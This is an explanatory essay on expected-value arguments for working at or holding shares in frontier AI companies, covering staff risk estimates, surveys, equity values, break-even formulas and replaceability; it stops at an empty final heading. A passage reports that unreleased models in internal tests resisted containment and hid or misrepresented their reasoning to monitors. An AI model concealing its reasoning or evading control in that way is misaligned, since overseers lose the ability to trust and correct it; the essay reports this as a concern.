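# Expected-value arguments for working at, or owning shares in, AI companies that one thinks could cause catastrophe

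## People who build AI and think it could be catastrophic

Some people who build the most capable AI systems, and some who own shares in the companies that build them, think the technology could end in catastrophe. In this debate, catastrophe usually means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, though some people use the word more loosely. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier AI companies, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who think AI could be catastrophic but still work for or invest in one of these companies often defend the choice by weighing the chance of disaster against money, a say in how the technology develops, or the good that AI could do. Philosophers and economists call this an expected-value argument. Whether it succeeds depends on numbers that the people who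 make it rarely write down.

### What staff have said

The belief reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (quoted in Welch, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (alignment means getting AI systems to behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put his own estimate above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and was not clearly on track to get one. Earlier warnings of this kind had mostly come from people who were leaving, but Hubinger was staying,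 as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. So was Samuel Marks, a second Anthropic team leader who spoke up that week.

Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said the companies carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing developers who would be less careful. He also said that existing methods can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align them. He does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will make the worst outcomes less likely.

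Hubinger's 10% is one expert's judgement, and Marks's remark about seniority is an insider's impression, not based on a count. The remark does fit what some of the most senior people have said in public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records that four of the company's seven founders signed the Center for AI Safety's public statement on extinction risk. But "really, really badly" could include outcomes well short of extinction, so Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10% are not directly comparable. Axios also notes that inside a lab a figure like 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. That is fair in conversation, but it becomes a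 problem once someone multiplies by the figure, because the calculation treats 10% as ten times 1% even if the speaker only meant to convey uncertainty.

By November, the worry was about particular models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. In internal tests, these models had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control, and some had hidden their reasoning or given a misleading version of it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say the companies should stop training new models. Employees who knew what release would involve said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

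OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even when that costs it money. The report is good evidence of a serious dispute but weaker evidence of its size, since the sources are anonymous and nobody counted the "many". The belief that a model is unsafe to release is also narrower than Hubinger's. A model that would help criminals break into banks could be unfit for release without threatening anyone's survival.

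### How common the belief is

The closest thing to a count of these people is the list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of the leading AI companies published in July 2026. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list on July 28, when it had 1,134 names, including 533 people who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. About 200 more people signed later. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so its July signatories equal about a tenth of its staff.

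It is hard to infer someone's beliefs about extinction from whether they signed the letter. People might sign because they worry about job losses or cyberattacks, while someone who puts extinction at 30% might not sign because they distrust the government or never saw the letter. Signing also didn't take much defiance. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter and that both their companies endorsed it.

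Surveys have asked for probabilities, but mostly from people outside this group. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers, and the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the wording mentioned losing control of advanced systems. In a later round, half the respondents again gave 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, declined to take part in the later round because he thought the questions were written from the point of view of people already worried about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes his objection.

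Researchers mention existential risk less often when the question is open-ended. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed 3,718 answers to the question of what worries researchers most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and the share was the same in industry as in universities, though a larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future systems. This can be consistent with the results of surveys that ask about extinction directly. A researcher may think extinction has a one-in-twenty chance and still worry more about fraud or surveillance, or may never think about extinction until a questionnaire mentions it.

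People who work on the risk professionally give higher estimates. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential security. Their median estimate for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, their mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The write-up includes a warning that the group is self-selected. People who think the risk is tiny do not usually go to such summits.

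Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of them expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults, and that more than half think it could by then do at least four-fifths of their current job. Their expectation of very powerful systems very soon makes Marks's description of them plausible, but the study's key findings cover capabilities, productivity and jobs, not the probability of catastrophe. Belief in a serious risk is openly held and respected at the top of Anthropic, and hundreds of staff across the industry want the means to slow down. The share of them who would agree with Hubinger's 10% is unknown.

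### What the companies pay

These people also have a great deal of money at stake, most of it in equity, which means shares in the company or rights to shares. Employees usually receive equity over time, on a schedule called vesting. Someone whose grant vests evenly over four years, and who leaves after two, keeps half. Two common forms of equity are stock options and restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants the option, so it gains value as the share price rises. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once certain conditions are met, normally including continued employment.

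Shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because they don't trade on an open market. Before Anthropic went public, some employees had privately sold part of their holdings to investors, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, in the largest stock market debut in history. Anthropic (2026) announced that the company and a few existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising about $93.5 billion, and that seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion's worth.

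The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They then fell as low as $73.85 before recovering to $106.45 on November 30, the last price in AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), which implies a value of about $1.9 trillion on the same share count. OpenAI is still private. Its latest target valuation, which it had already reduced, was $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

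Anthropic's prospectus, the legal document that describes its share offering to investors, lists about 1.77 billion shares under employee options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) values them at $232.5 billion at $83 a share, or $43.9 million for the average employee. That figure does not subtract tax or the price that option holders must pay for their shares, and it includes equity that employees have yet to earn by staying. The average also changes with the share price, from about $39 million at the November low to $56 million at the November 30 price.

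The median employee probably has a good deal less than the average. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, cites an estimate that at least 400 early hires hold $100 million or more. Firoz (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires*, puts that group at 600, and the 5,100 in the title are nearly everyone at the company. Staff cannot sell all their stock at once. According to Fore, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% on the first trading day, and another 35% becomes eligible after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Ongoing pay is also high. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the cost at more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year.

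Since the listing, anyone with a brokerage account can face the employee's question on a smaller scale. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the prospectus warned buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### Expected value, and whose value

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a lottery ticket costs $1 and has a 1 in 100 chance of paying $150, the expected prize is 0.01 × $150, or $1.50. Subtracting the ticket price leaves an expected gain of 50 cents. A buyer would gain about that much per ticket, on average, over a great many tickets, even though 99 in 100 buyers lose their dollar.

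In another version, the ticket is free and has a 99% chance of paying the holder $100. Otherwise, it pays nothing and a stranger loses $50,000. The expected value is a gain of $99 (0.99 × $100) if we count only the holder, but a loss of $401 ($99 − 0.01 × $50,000) if we also count the stranger. The probabilities and payments are the same in both calculations, so the result changes sign only because the second includes the stranger's loss.

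Choices about AI companies have the same structure, but with more kinds of payoff. The simplest is wealth, in salary and shares, which goes first to the person who earns it. Another is influence, which can be a say in how a company trains and releases its models, or a larger public audience because of where one works. Its value depends on what its holder manages to do with it. The third is the value of the future AI might bring if things go well, such as cures for diseases or an end to poverty, which would not depend on anyone owning shares. The July letter, which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, refers to this payoff as "a dramatically better future".

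Each payoff may fall on different people: oneself, everyone now alive, or future generations. The owner of wealth can pass it to others by giving it away, and Anthropic's founders, each worth about $19.9 billion at the offer price, have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes. The loss from a catastrophe is harder to redirect. About 5,300 people share Anthropic's staff equity, whereas extinction would kill more than 8 billion people and would also harm future generations, if never existing counts as a loss.

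People often switch between these payoffs and groups without saying so. Suppose an engineer reasons that AI could cure most diseases, that this is worth a 10% risk, and that accepting a job offer from a frontier company is therefore justified. The first two steps concern everyone alive and whether the technology is worth having, but the conclusion concerns one job, whose surest payoff is the engineer's own equity. To justify the conclusion, the engineer would have to show that taking the job makes the cures more likely or brings them sooner, and then weigh that against whatever risk the job adds. Hubinger's 10% doesn't measure that added risk, because it is a probability for the world as a whole, whoever employs him.

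An investor can similarly measure harm and benefit by different standards, arguing that a few shares are too small a holding to affect the danger but that buying them helps bring about a better future. A holding too small to do damage is probably also too small to do that kind of good, which leaves only the return on the shares. That may be a good reason to buy them, but it is a benefit to the investor rather than the benefit to humanity that the argument started with.

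## Setting the choice out as a calculation

An engineer who infers the value of a job at an AI company from the value of AI is comparing things that don't match. Writing out the calculation makes the mismatch easier to notice than it is in conversation. The calculation requires a list of options and three numbers, one of which is very small and unknown.

### The options

Someone thinking of joining a frontier AI company, staying at one, or holding its shares should compare that option with the best alternative they would realistically take. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, suggests several alternatives for people who want to reduce the risk: government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR that test models for dangerous abilities, think tanks, university groups, and firms that build AI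 products without advancing the most capable systems. A shareholder's alternative might be a broad stock fund, which probably still holds some Google shares.

Doing nothing is rarely the real alternative to taking a job, and treating it as one can reverse the answer. Suppose a safety job at a frontier company would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100 million, while a job at a nonprofit would lower it by three in 100 million. The company job reduces the risk compared with doing nothing, but taking it instead of the nonprofit job leaves the risk two in 100 million higher.

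In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was quitting a grant-maker to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Much of his doubt about the move was over whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and he thought this was also the most likely reason he would eventually leave Anthropic.

The options also need to be specific. "Working at Anthropic" could mean safety research, sales, or capabilities work (making AI systems more powerful). 80,000 Hours thinks most roles at frontier companies mainly speed up progress towards dangerous systems, but some can reduce the risk even at a company that raises it overall. Someone who already has such a job faces a different choice from an applicant, because leaving means giving up unvested shares and any influence they have built up.

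### Whether to build it, and whether to take part

Carlsmith separates the question of whether anyone should be building this technology from whether a particular person should take part, given that others are building it, and he answers the two differently. He took the job, although he doesn't believe that the technology's medical, economic and other direct benefits currently justify any company in developing superintelligence. He puts the chance that it destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks the benefits probably don't justify development even for a selfish person, who would likely do better if developers waited a few years and learned how to build it safely. In his view, the only viable defence of trying to build it is that someone else otherwise would.

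Carlsmith's double-digit figure, like Hubinger's 10%, is a probability for the world as a whole, and his decision depends on whether his working at Anthropic raises or lowers it. The figure alone therefore doesn't support one reader's complaint that his post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". The same reader made a better objection, that Carlsmith might do more good as a lobbyist or diplomat working towards an international treaty. This bears directly on the choice because it concerns his best alternative.

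Conversely, someone may think AI is well worth building and still refuse a job at a careless company, because helping that company would make a good outcome less likely.

For some dangerous projects, the two questions are nearly the same. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that when critics worried that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, the people in charge could have avoided the risk by not turning the machines on. An ordinary employee or shareholder of an AI company can't prevent the risk from AI on their own.

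Even though others will build AI anyway, one more engineer might cause a dangerous system to be built slightly sooner, or might catch a flaw that others would have missed.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic itself probably does more good than harm, but he says this is "not a decisive crux" for him, provided that his own presence would help. He accepts that, to a first approximation, an employee should expect to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. Someone who joins a harmful company to do good therefore needs to explain specifically why their work would have a different effect.

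### The formula and the break-even risk

Let δ (delta) be the change in the probability of catastrophe that the choice causes, compared with the best alternative. It is positive if the choice makes catastrophe more likely and negative if it makes catastrophe less likely. Let N be the number of lives at stake, and let B be the other good that the choice does beyond the alternative, counted in lives saved. Then:

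net value = B − δN

The product δN is an expected number of deaths. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. If a choice raises the probability of catastrophe by one in ten million, it causes 8.2 billion × 0.0000001, or 820, expected deaths. If it lowers the probability by the same amount, it saves 820 lives in expectation. The choice will almost certainly not affect whether a catastrophe happens, but it has a very small chance of causing or preventing one, so nobody expects the actual number of deaths caused or prevented to be 820.

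The same multiplication came up in the collider debate. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of a collider destroying the Earth was below two in 100 million, and called this safe. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, replied that this bound still allowed up to 120 expected deaths, though he stressed that the true risk could be much lower. Ord and colleagues add that people can accept the multiplication without agreeing on how much extra weight to give to disasters. On both views they consider, a probability p of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of a fraction p of the population.

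The net value is zero when δ = B/N. This is the break-even risk, the added probability of catastrophe at which a choice's expected harm equals its benefits. If a choice does other good equal to saving 100 lives, the break-even risk is 100 ÷ 8.2 billion, or one in 82 million. For 1,000 lives, it is one in 8.2 million. A person doesn't need a precise value for δ, only to know whether it is above or below the break-even risk.

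Kent recounts an interview in which the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set such a threshold, saying he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. At that risk, with today's population, a project would need benefits worth about 24,600 lives to break even.

The table below holds B at 100 lives and varies the size and sign of δ.

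| Size of the change in probability | Expected lives lost or saved | Net value if the risk rises | Net value if the risk falls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,200 | −8,100 | +8,300 |
| 1 in 10 million | 820 | −720 | +920 |
| 1 in 100 million | 82 | +18 | +182 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8.2 | +92 | +108 |

The net value in these rows ranges from a loss of 8,100 lives to a gain of 8,300, yet nobody could tell which row is right by watching what happens after one person takes a job. The other two inputs, N and B, are also disputed but easier to handle. N would be far larger if it included future generations, and perhaps smaller for a catastrophe that left people alive but powerless. B depends largely on how many lives a donation can save.

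A very small share of the total contribution can also amount to many expected deaths. An adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours reasoned that about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine learning conference in 2021, so one more capabilities researcher would add only one part in 6,000. If, for illustration, the work of all 6,000 raised the probability of catastrophe by six percentage points and each contributed equally, one researcher's share would be one in 100,000, or 82,000 expected deaths.

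### Why the overall risk hardly enters

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% does not appear in the formula. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the person takes the alternative. The expected number of survivors is then (1 − p)N under the alternative and (1 − p − δ)N under the choice in question. The choice therefore changes the expected number of survivors by −δN, whatever the value of p. Raising the risk from 10% to 10.00001% reduces that number by 820, and so does raising it from 50% to 50.00001%.

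The overall risk does affect B, because most benefits depend on the world surviving. A benefit of 100 lives that depends entirely on avoiding catastrophe has an expected value of about 100 × (1 − p) lives. That is 99 lives when p is 1% and 50 when p is 50%. Someone who goes from thinking catastrophe very unlikely to thinking it 50% likely therefore roughly halves both B and the break-even risk, which affects the calculation far less than a tenfold error in δ would.

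The overall risk can also affect people's estimates of δ, since they often estimate the effect of safety work as a fraction of the total danger. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) did this for a student starting a career in safety research. It multiplied the career's reduction in risk by the number of people at stake, including future generations, and valued the result as equivalent to donating $13.6 million to effective charities. At Hazem's $4,000 per life, this is 3,400 lives. With 90 billion people at stake, that implies the career lowers the probability of catastrophe by about one in 26 million. Counting only people alive today, it would save about 310 lives.

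Hazem started from a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group then pointed out that its published figure was 25%. The result is proportional to this input, so the correction alone multiplies the result by about 33. Hazem also guessed that each doubling of safety research cuts the risk by 5%, and that 30% of the new researcher's work would not have happened otherwise. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, which uses much simpler models and assumes a total risk above 20%, gives average risk reductions of between 10 and 286 in a million for one extra career. The largest is more than 7,000 times the reduction in Hazem's calculation.

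Hazem also counted ordinary charitable donations at only about 74% of their face value. Nearly all of that discount comes from a 28.5% chance that AI goes well and soon ends global poverty, in which case most of the people the donation saved would have lived anyway. Very little comes from catastrophe, which had a 0.2% chance over the period in the calculation. The prospect of a good future can therefore reduce B too.

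### When the sign is uncertain

Commenting on Hazem's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on extinction risk from AI, said that the size of a person's effect was the easy part and the hard part was "having the sign end up positive", meaning doing good overall (a negative δ in the formula). He thought that even useless safety work does harm because it distracts people. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, believed that much past safety research had made things worse by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development.

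80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. It has helped developers control AI systems, but it has also arguably sped up the whole field and left less time for safety work. The charity guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, though it says people dispute which research has done so.

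It is also uncertain whether capabilities work does more good than harm. If AI progress slowed while the supply of computing power kept growing, progress might later jump suddenly, which would be harder to manage. The charity still thinks avoiding work that mainly speeds up AI is a reasonable rule of thumb.

Suppose a choice has a probability q of raising the risk by one in ten million, and otherwise lowers it by the same amount. The expected change in deaths is 820 × (2q − 1). If q is 10%, the choice saves 656 lives in expectation. At 45% it saves 82, at 50% the effects cancel, and at 55% it causes 82 deaths. Few people could justify an estimate of 45% over one of 55% in a judgement like this.

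The good and bad effects may also differ in size. Consider a job with an 80% chance of lowering the risk by one in 100 million and a 20% chance of raising it by one in ten million. The expected gain is 0.8 × 82, or about 66 lives, and the expected loss is 0.2 × 820, or 164 lives. The expected net loss is about 98 lives, even though the job will probably lower the risk.

Many choices may have no effect. Mo Putera, another commenter on Hazem's post, pointed to the default settings that the research group Rethink Priorities uses for a small AI safety project. These give the project a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. If a good effect lowered the risk by one in ten million and a bad effect raised it by the same amount, the expected gain would fall from 820 lives to about 12.

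If the work is equally likely to raise or lower the risk, and by the same amount, δN is zero and the choice depends only on B. Anyone with a good offer therefore has an incentive to conclude that nobody can know which way the effect goes. Ord and colleagues accept this sort of cancellation for dropping a pencil, because there is no plausible way for that to end the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. But there are plausible ways for frontier AI work to raise the risk and plausible ways for it to lower the risk, so someone who thinks they balance exactly has to argue for that.

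An argument that δ is negligible may be wrong, and Ord and colleagues show that for very small risks this possibility can account for most of the estimate. Suppose an engineer concludes that a job adds one in a billion to the risk, but there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed, in which case the job adds one in a million. The combined figure is about 11 in a billion, and expected deaths rise from 8 to 90. Ord and colleagues are discussing probabilities, which can't fall below zero, so an error in a tiny estimate nearly always means the true figure is higher. But δ is a change in probability and can be negative, so a flaw in the engineer's reasoning could equally mean that the job reduces the risk. The possibility of error should raise the estimate only if the likely mistakes, on balance, understate the harm.

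### Why the best-looking estimate is usually too high

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even when no single estimate is biased. In its simplest example, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, because picking the highest estimate favours options whose errors are positive, but the chosen option is still worth zero. The effect is weaker when the true values are far apart, which remained true after Smith and Winkler corrected their simulated figures in 2007.

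The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects and found that the highest estimate was typically about 25% too high. In another version, half the projects were no better on average than the rest, but their estimates had errors four times as large. One of these speculative projects had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Always choosing the project with the highest estimate from the well-measured half saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall.

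A frontier AI job resembles the speculative projects because an estimate of δ might be wrong by a factor of a thousand, whereas a nurse can roughly estimate the good that nursing does. A person comparing several careers may find that the AI job ranks first mainly because its estimate had the most room for error. Similarly, if a hundred engineers make unbiased estimates of a job whose true value is zero, about half will get a positive number, and those are the ones who will apply.

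Smith and Winkler propose correcting for this by averaging the estimate with a prior, the value one would have expected before doing the calculation. The estimate gets a weight of 1/(1 + r²), where r is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the true values. In titotal's simulation, this gives estimates for the well-measured projects a weight of 0.8 and those for the speculative ones 0.2. Nobody can observe either spread directly, so in practice the correction also depends on guesses.

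The correction to δ could be severe. If the errors are ten times as spread out as the true values, the estimate gets a weight of about 1%, and with a prior mean of zero, an estimated 820 lives saved shrinks to 8. Someone might instead start from Carlsmith's rule that employees strengthen whatever their company is already doing, and think that a typical employee there raises the risk by one in 100 million. With that prior, the same estimate would become an expected loss of about 73 lives.

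## How much one employee changes

People who argue that a job barely affects the risk (that δ is close to zero) often say that if they don't do it, someone else will. Glover (1975) noted that in some cases most people would not take this excuse seriously, but that it is very hard to dispute for anyone who judges decisions by their consequences. Whether it works for a job at an AI company depends on who would take the job instead and what they would otherwise be doing.

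### The replaceability argument

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher MacAskill (2013) began with the example of Sophie, who saves ten lives a week by working for a charity. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less able, who would have saved nine. Her decision to take the job therefore saves one life a week. The other nine are due to her replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work.

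MacAskill then applied the argument to jobs that do harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives away much of her pay. If she turned the job down, someone else would take it, so the company would emit about as much carbon dioxide either way. It might even emit less with her there, because she cares about the climate and the typical petroleum engineer doesn't. But her donations would not happen without her. An engineer could defend a well-paid job at a dangerous AI company in the same way, as long as the next candidate would do at least as much harm.

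The two examples rest on different assumptions about the next candidate. At the charity, Sophie does better work than her replacement would because the charity is good at choosing staff. But harmful companies are good at choosing staff too, and if the work itself is harmful, a better engineer does more harm. MacAskill's most striking case avoids this problem because Oskar Schindler deliberately ran his munitions factories less efficiently than another manager would have, but most people who apply to AI companies intend to do the job well.

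80,000 Hours used to offer replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) corrects that position and apologises for it. It points out that the employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, that the top candidate may be much better than the next one, and that the candidate who loses out will work somewhere else. Even if half the harm from a very harmful job would have happened anyway, the other half is still a lot of harm.

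In its guide to AI companies, 80,000 Hours adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest these companies are short of talent, so a larger supply of capable people means more work gets done. Anthropic's pay supports this, since a company would keep hiring at more than $1.2 million a year per person only if it expected each one to add a lot.

### A replacement who is 90% as productive

Suppose a researcher doing capabilities work would raise the probability of a catastrophe that kills 8.2 billion people by one in ten million, which is 820 expected deaths. If the researcher declined the job, the company would certainly hire the next candidate, who would be 90% as productive and would otherwise work outside AI. That candidate's work would cause 738 expected deaths, so the researcher adds 82 by taking the job. If taking it also does other good equivalent to saving 100 lives, the net benefit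 is equivalent to saving 18.

That is the most favourable case. Let f be the chance that the company fills the post with the next candidate, and let g be the share of that candidate's AI work that would go ahead at another company if they lost out. The expected deaths that the researcher adds are then:

820 × [1 − 0.9 × f × (1 − g)]

| Chance that the company fills the post anyway | Share of the other candidate's work that moves elsewhere in AI | Added expected deaths | Net value with 100 lives of other good |
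|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0% | 82 | +18 |
| 80% | 0% | 230 | −130 |
| 100% | 50% | 451 | −351 |
| 80% | 50% | 525 | −425 |
| 100% | 100% | 820 | −720 |

In the last row, the other candidate joins a rival and does the same work there, in a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. The industry gains one full researcher, so replaceability does not reduce the harm at all.

The rival's post might have gone to a third person, who would have left a gap somewhere else. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised comparing a person only with their replacement, because this ignores the chain of replacements. When AI companies want more good researchers than they can find, the chain probably ends soon, at a post nobody fills. A physicist who moves into AI may therefore add nearly a full researcher to the field, while someone who moves from one AI company to another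 adds much less. 80,000 Hours suggests asking a prospective employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you.

The same discount for replaceability applies to safety work, so people can't use it to dismiss the harm of a capabilities job and then take full credit for a safety job. A safety researcher who would lower the risk by one in ten million saves 820 lives in expectation if nobody else would do the work, but only 82 if the next candidate is 90% as good.

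Safety staff may be harder to replace, though. 80,000 Hours says some of these posts are very hard to fill because they require a lot of skill, a detailed understanding of the risks, and sometimes years of experience. A replacement might also be just as able but care about different things. An engineer who picks projects for their commercial value could be 90% as productive by the company's measures but reduce risk only 20% as much. In that case, the more safety-minded candidate saves 656 lives by taking the job.

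### Safety work that speeds AI up

Capabilities jobs differ in how much they speed up AI development. As of 2024, 80,000 Hours thought that training larger models on more data and computing power sped it up the most, while fine-tuning finished models and building products did so less. Products still matter because they attract investment, which pays for the next model. The same goes for sales, marketing and fundraising, even though they aren't technical capabilities work.

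Safety work that makes models easier to sell also speeds up AI, so a researcher's net effect depends on which parts of the work would have happened anyway. Suppose a safety project directly lowers the risk of catastrophe by three in 100 million but speeds up AI enough to raise it by two in 100 million. The project reduces the risk by one in 100 million, which prevents 82 expected deaths. Now suppose that, without this researcher, the company would still have got 90% of the commercial benefit, because it had good reason to pay for it, but only 30% of the safety benefit. The researcher then lowers the risk by 2.1 in 100 million and raises it by 0.2 in 100 million, which prevents about 156 expected deaths. Taking replaceability into account therefore favours safety work that the company has little commercial reason to do.

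### What the experts advised

80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered especially well informed whether someone who wants to reduce the risk should take a job that advances AI capabilities. Its *Anonymous advice* contains the 11 replies, which date from 2023 or earlier. The charity chose people with a range of views, so the number on each side is weak evidence of opinion in the field.

One respondent thought the main effect of capabilities work was to hasten "the destruction of everything", and that this outweighed any influence or insight a person might gain. That respondent would accept such work only in private, among people who understood the danger and could hold back an unsafe system. Another thought it unacceptable to publish advances or do anything that drew more people into the field. In contrast, one respondent thought capabilities work at a large company was probably good if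 it built trust between the leading companies and with the public, since a few companies that trust each other could agree on rules to stop reckless newcomers. In this respondent's view, making one major company 1% less inclined to expect betrayal by another would be enough to justify the job, but a contribution a tenth as large might be too small.

Several answers depended on seniority. One respondent thought junior staff at AI companies probably do more good by learning skills they can later use for safety than harm by advancing capabilities, but was wary of senior jobs in fundraising or publicity, which boost the company and teach little that is useful for safety. Another would support someone taking a very senior capabilities job to lobby for safety from within the company, but not a junior one for the same reason. Both warned that people who work at these companies tend to adopt their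 colleagues' views.

The respondents also disagreed about how much one researcher matters. One thought the effect of an extra engineer was usually small and easy to outweigh. Another replied that talent in AI is so concentrated that top researchers make a lot of progress on their own, so a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities helps both by speeding up safety work and by slowing capabilities.

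A researcher's expected contribution can be larger than the typical researcher's contribution. Suppose the top 1% of 6,000 researchers make half of all progress. Each of those 60 people contributes one part in 120, and each of the rest contributes one part in about 12,000. A newcomer with a 1% chance of being one of the 60 has an expected contribution of one part in 6,000, twice that of the typical researcher. Someone who reasons from the typical case will therefore underestimate the harm or good they might do. Being hired from a large pool of applicants also gives them some reason to put their chance above 1%.

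### Could safety work make the eventual disaster worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2025), offer a more radical argument about the sign of δ. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Refusing would be kinder, because a fall from four feet would break a few bones and a fall from higher up could kill her.

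The version about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. If we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

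It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The obvious objection to the first premise is that safety might improve fast enough to prevent any such failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety takes precision while destruction doesn't. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, chance fluctuations would sooner or later put danger ahead, and the later that happened, the more damage a failure would do.

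The better reply is that the argument compares only first failures, and more may follow. A climber who breaks an ankle may climb again. Suppose that without safety work, AI causes an early disaster that kills a million people. That is as many deaths as we would expect from a one in 8,200 chance of extinction. Refusing to do the safety work is therefore worthwhile only if the early disaster would cut the later risk of extinction by at least one in 8,200 more than the safety work would. It might if governments halted development in response, but companies might also fix the fault and carry on. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if their reasoning holds for one climb, it holds for every climb. But they admit they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks that a severe first failure would end the climbing and a mild one would not.

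*AI Safety* also concedes that some measures both prevent falls and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock let the climber get higher, but she can grab them on the way down, so the expected injury may be smaller even though the fall is longer. A commenter on the LessWrong forum objected that the paper overlooks the main measure many safety advocates want, which is to stop climbing.

The argument is most useful for choosing between safety jobs. Training a model to behave well in tests, so that the company can release it sooner, may do little to prevent a catastrophe. Work on detecting and shutting down a misbehaving system is more likely to help, since it could still limit the damage after other precautions fail.

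### Thousands of small contributions

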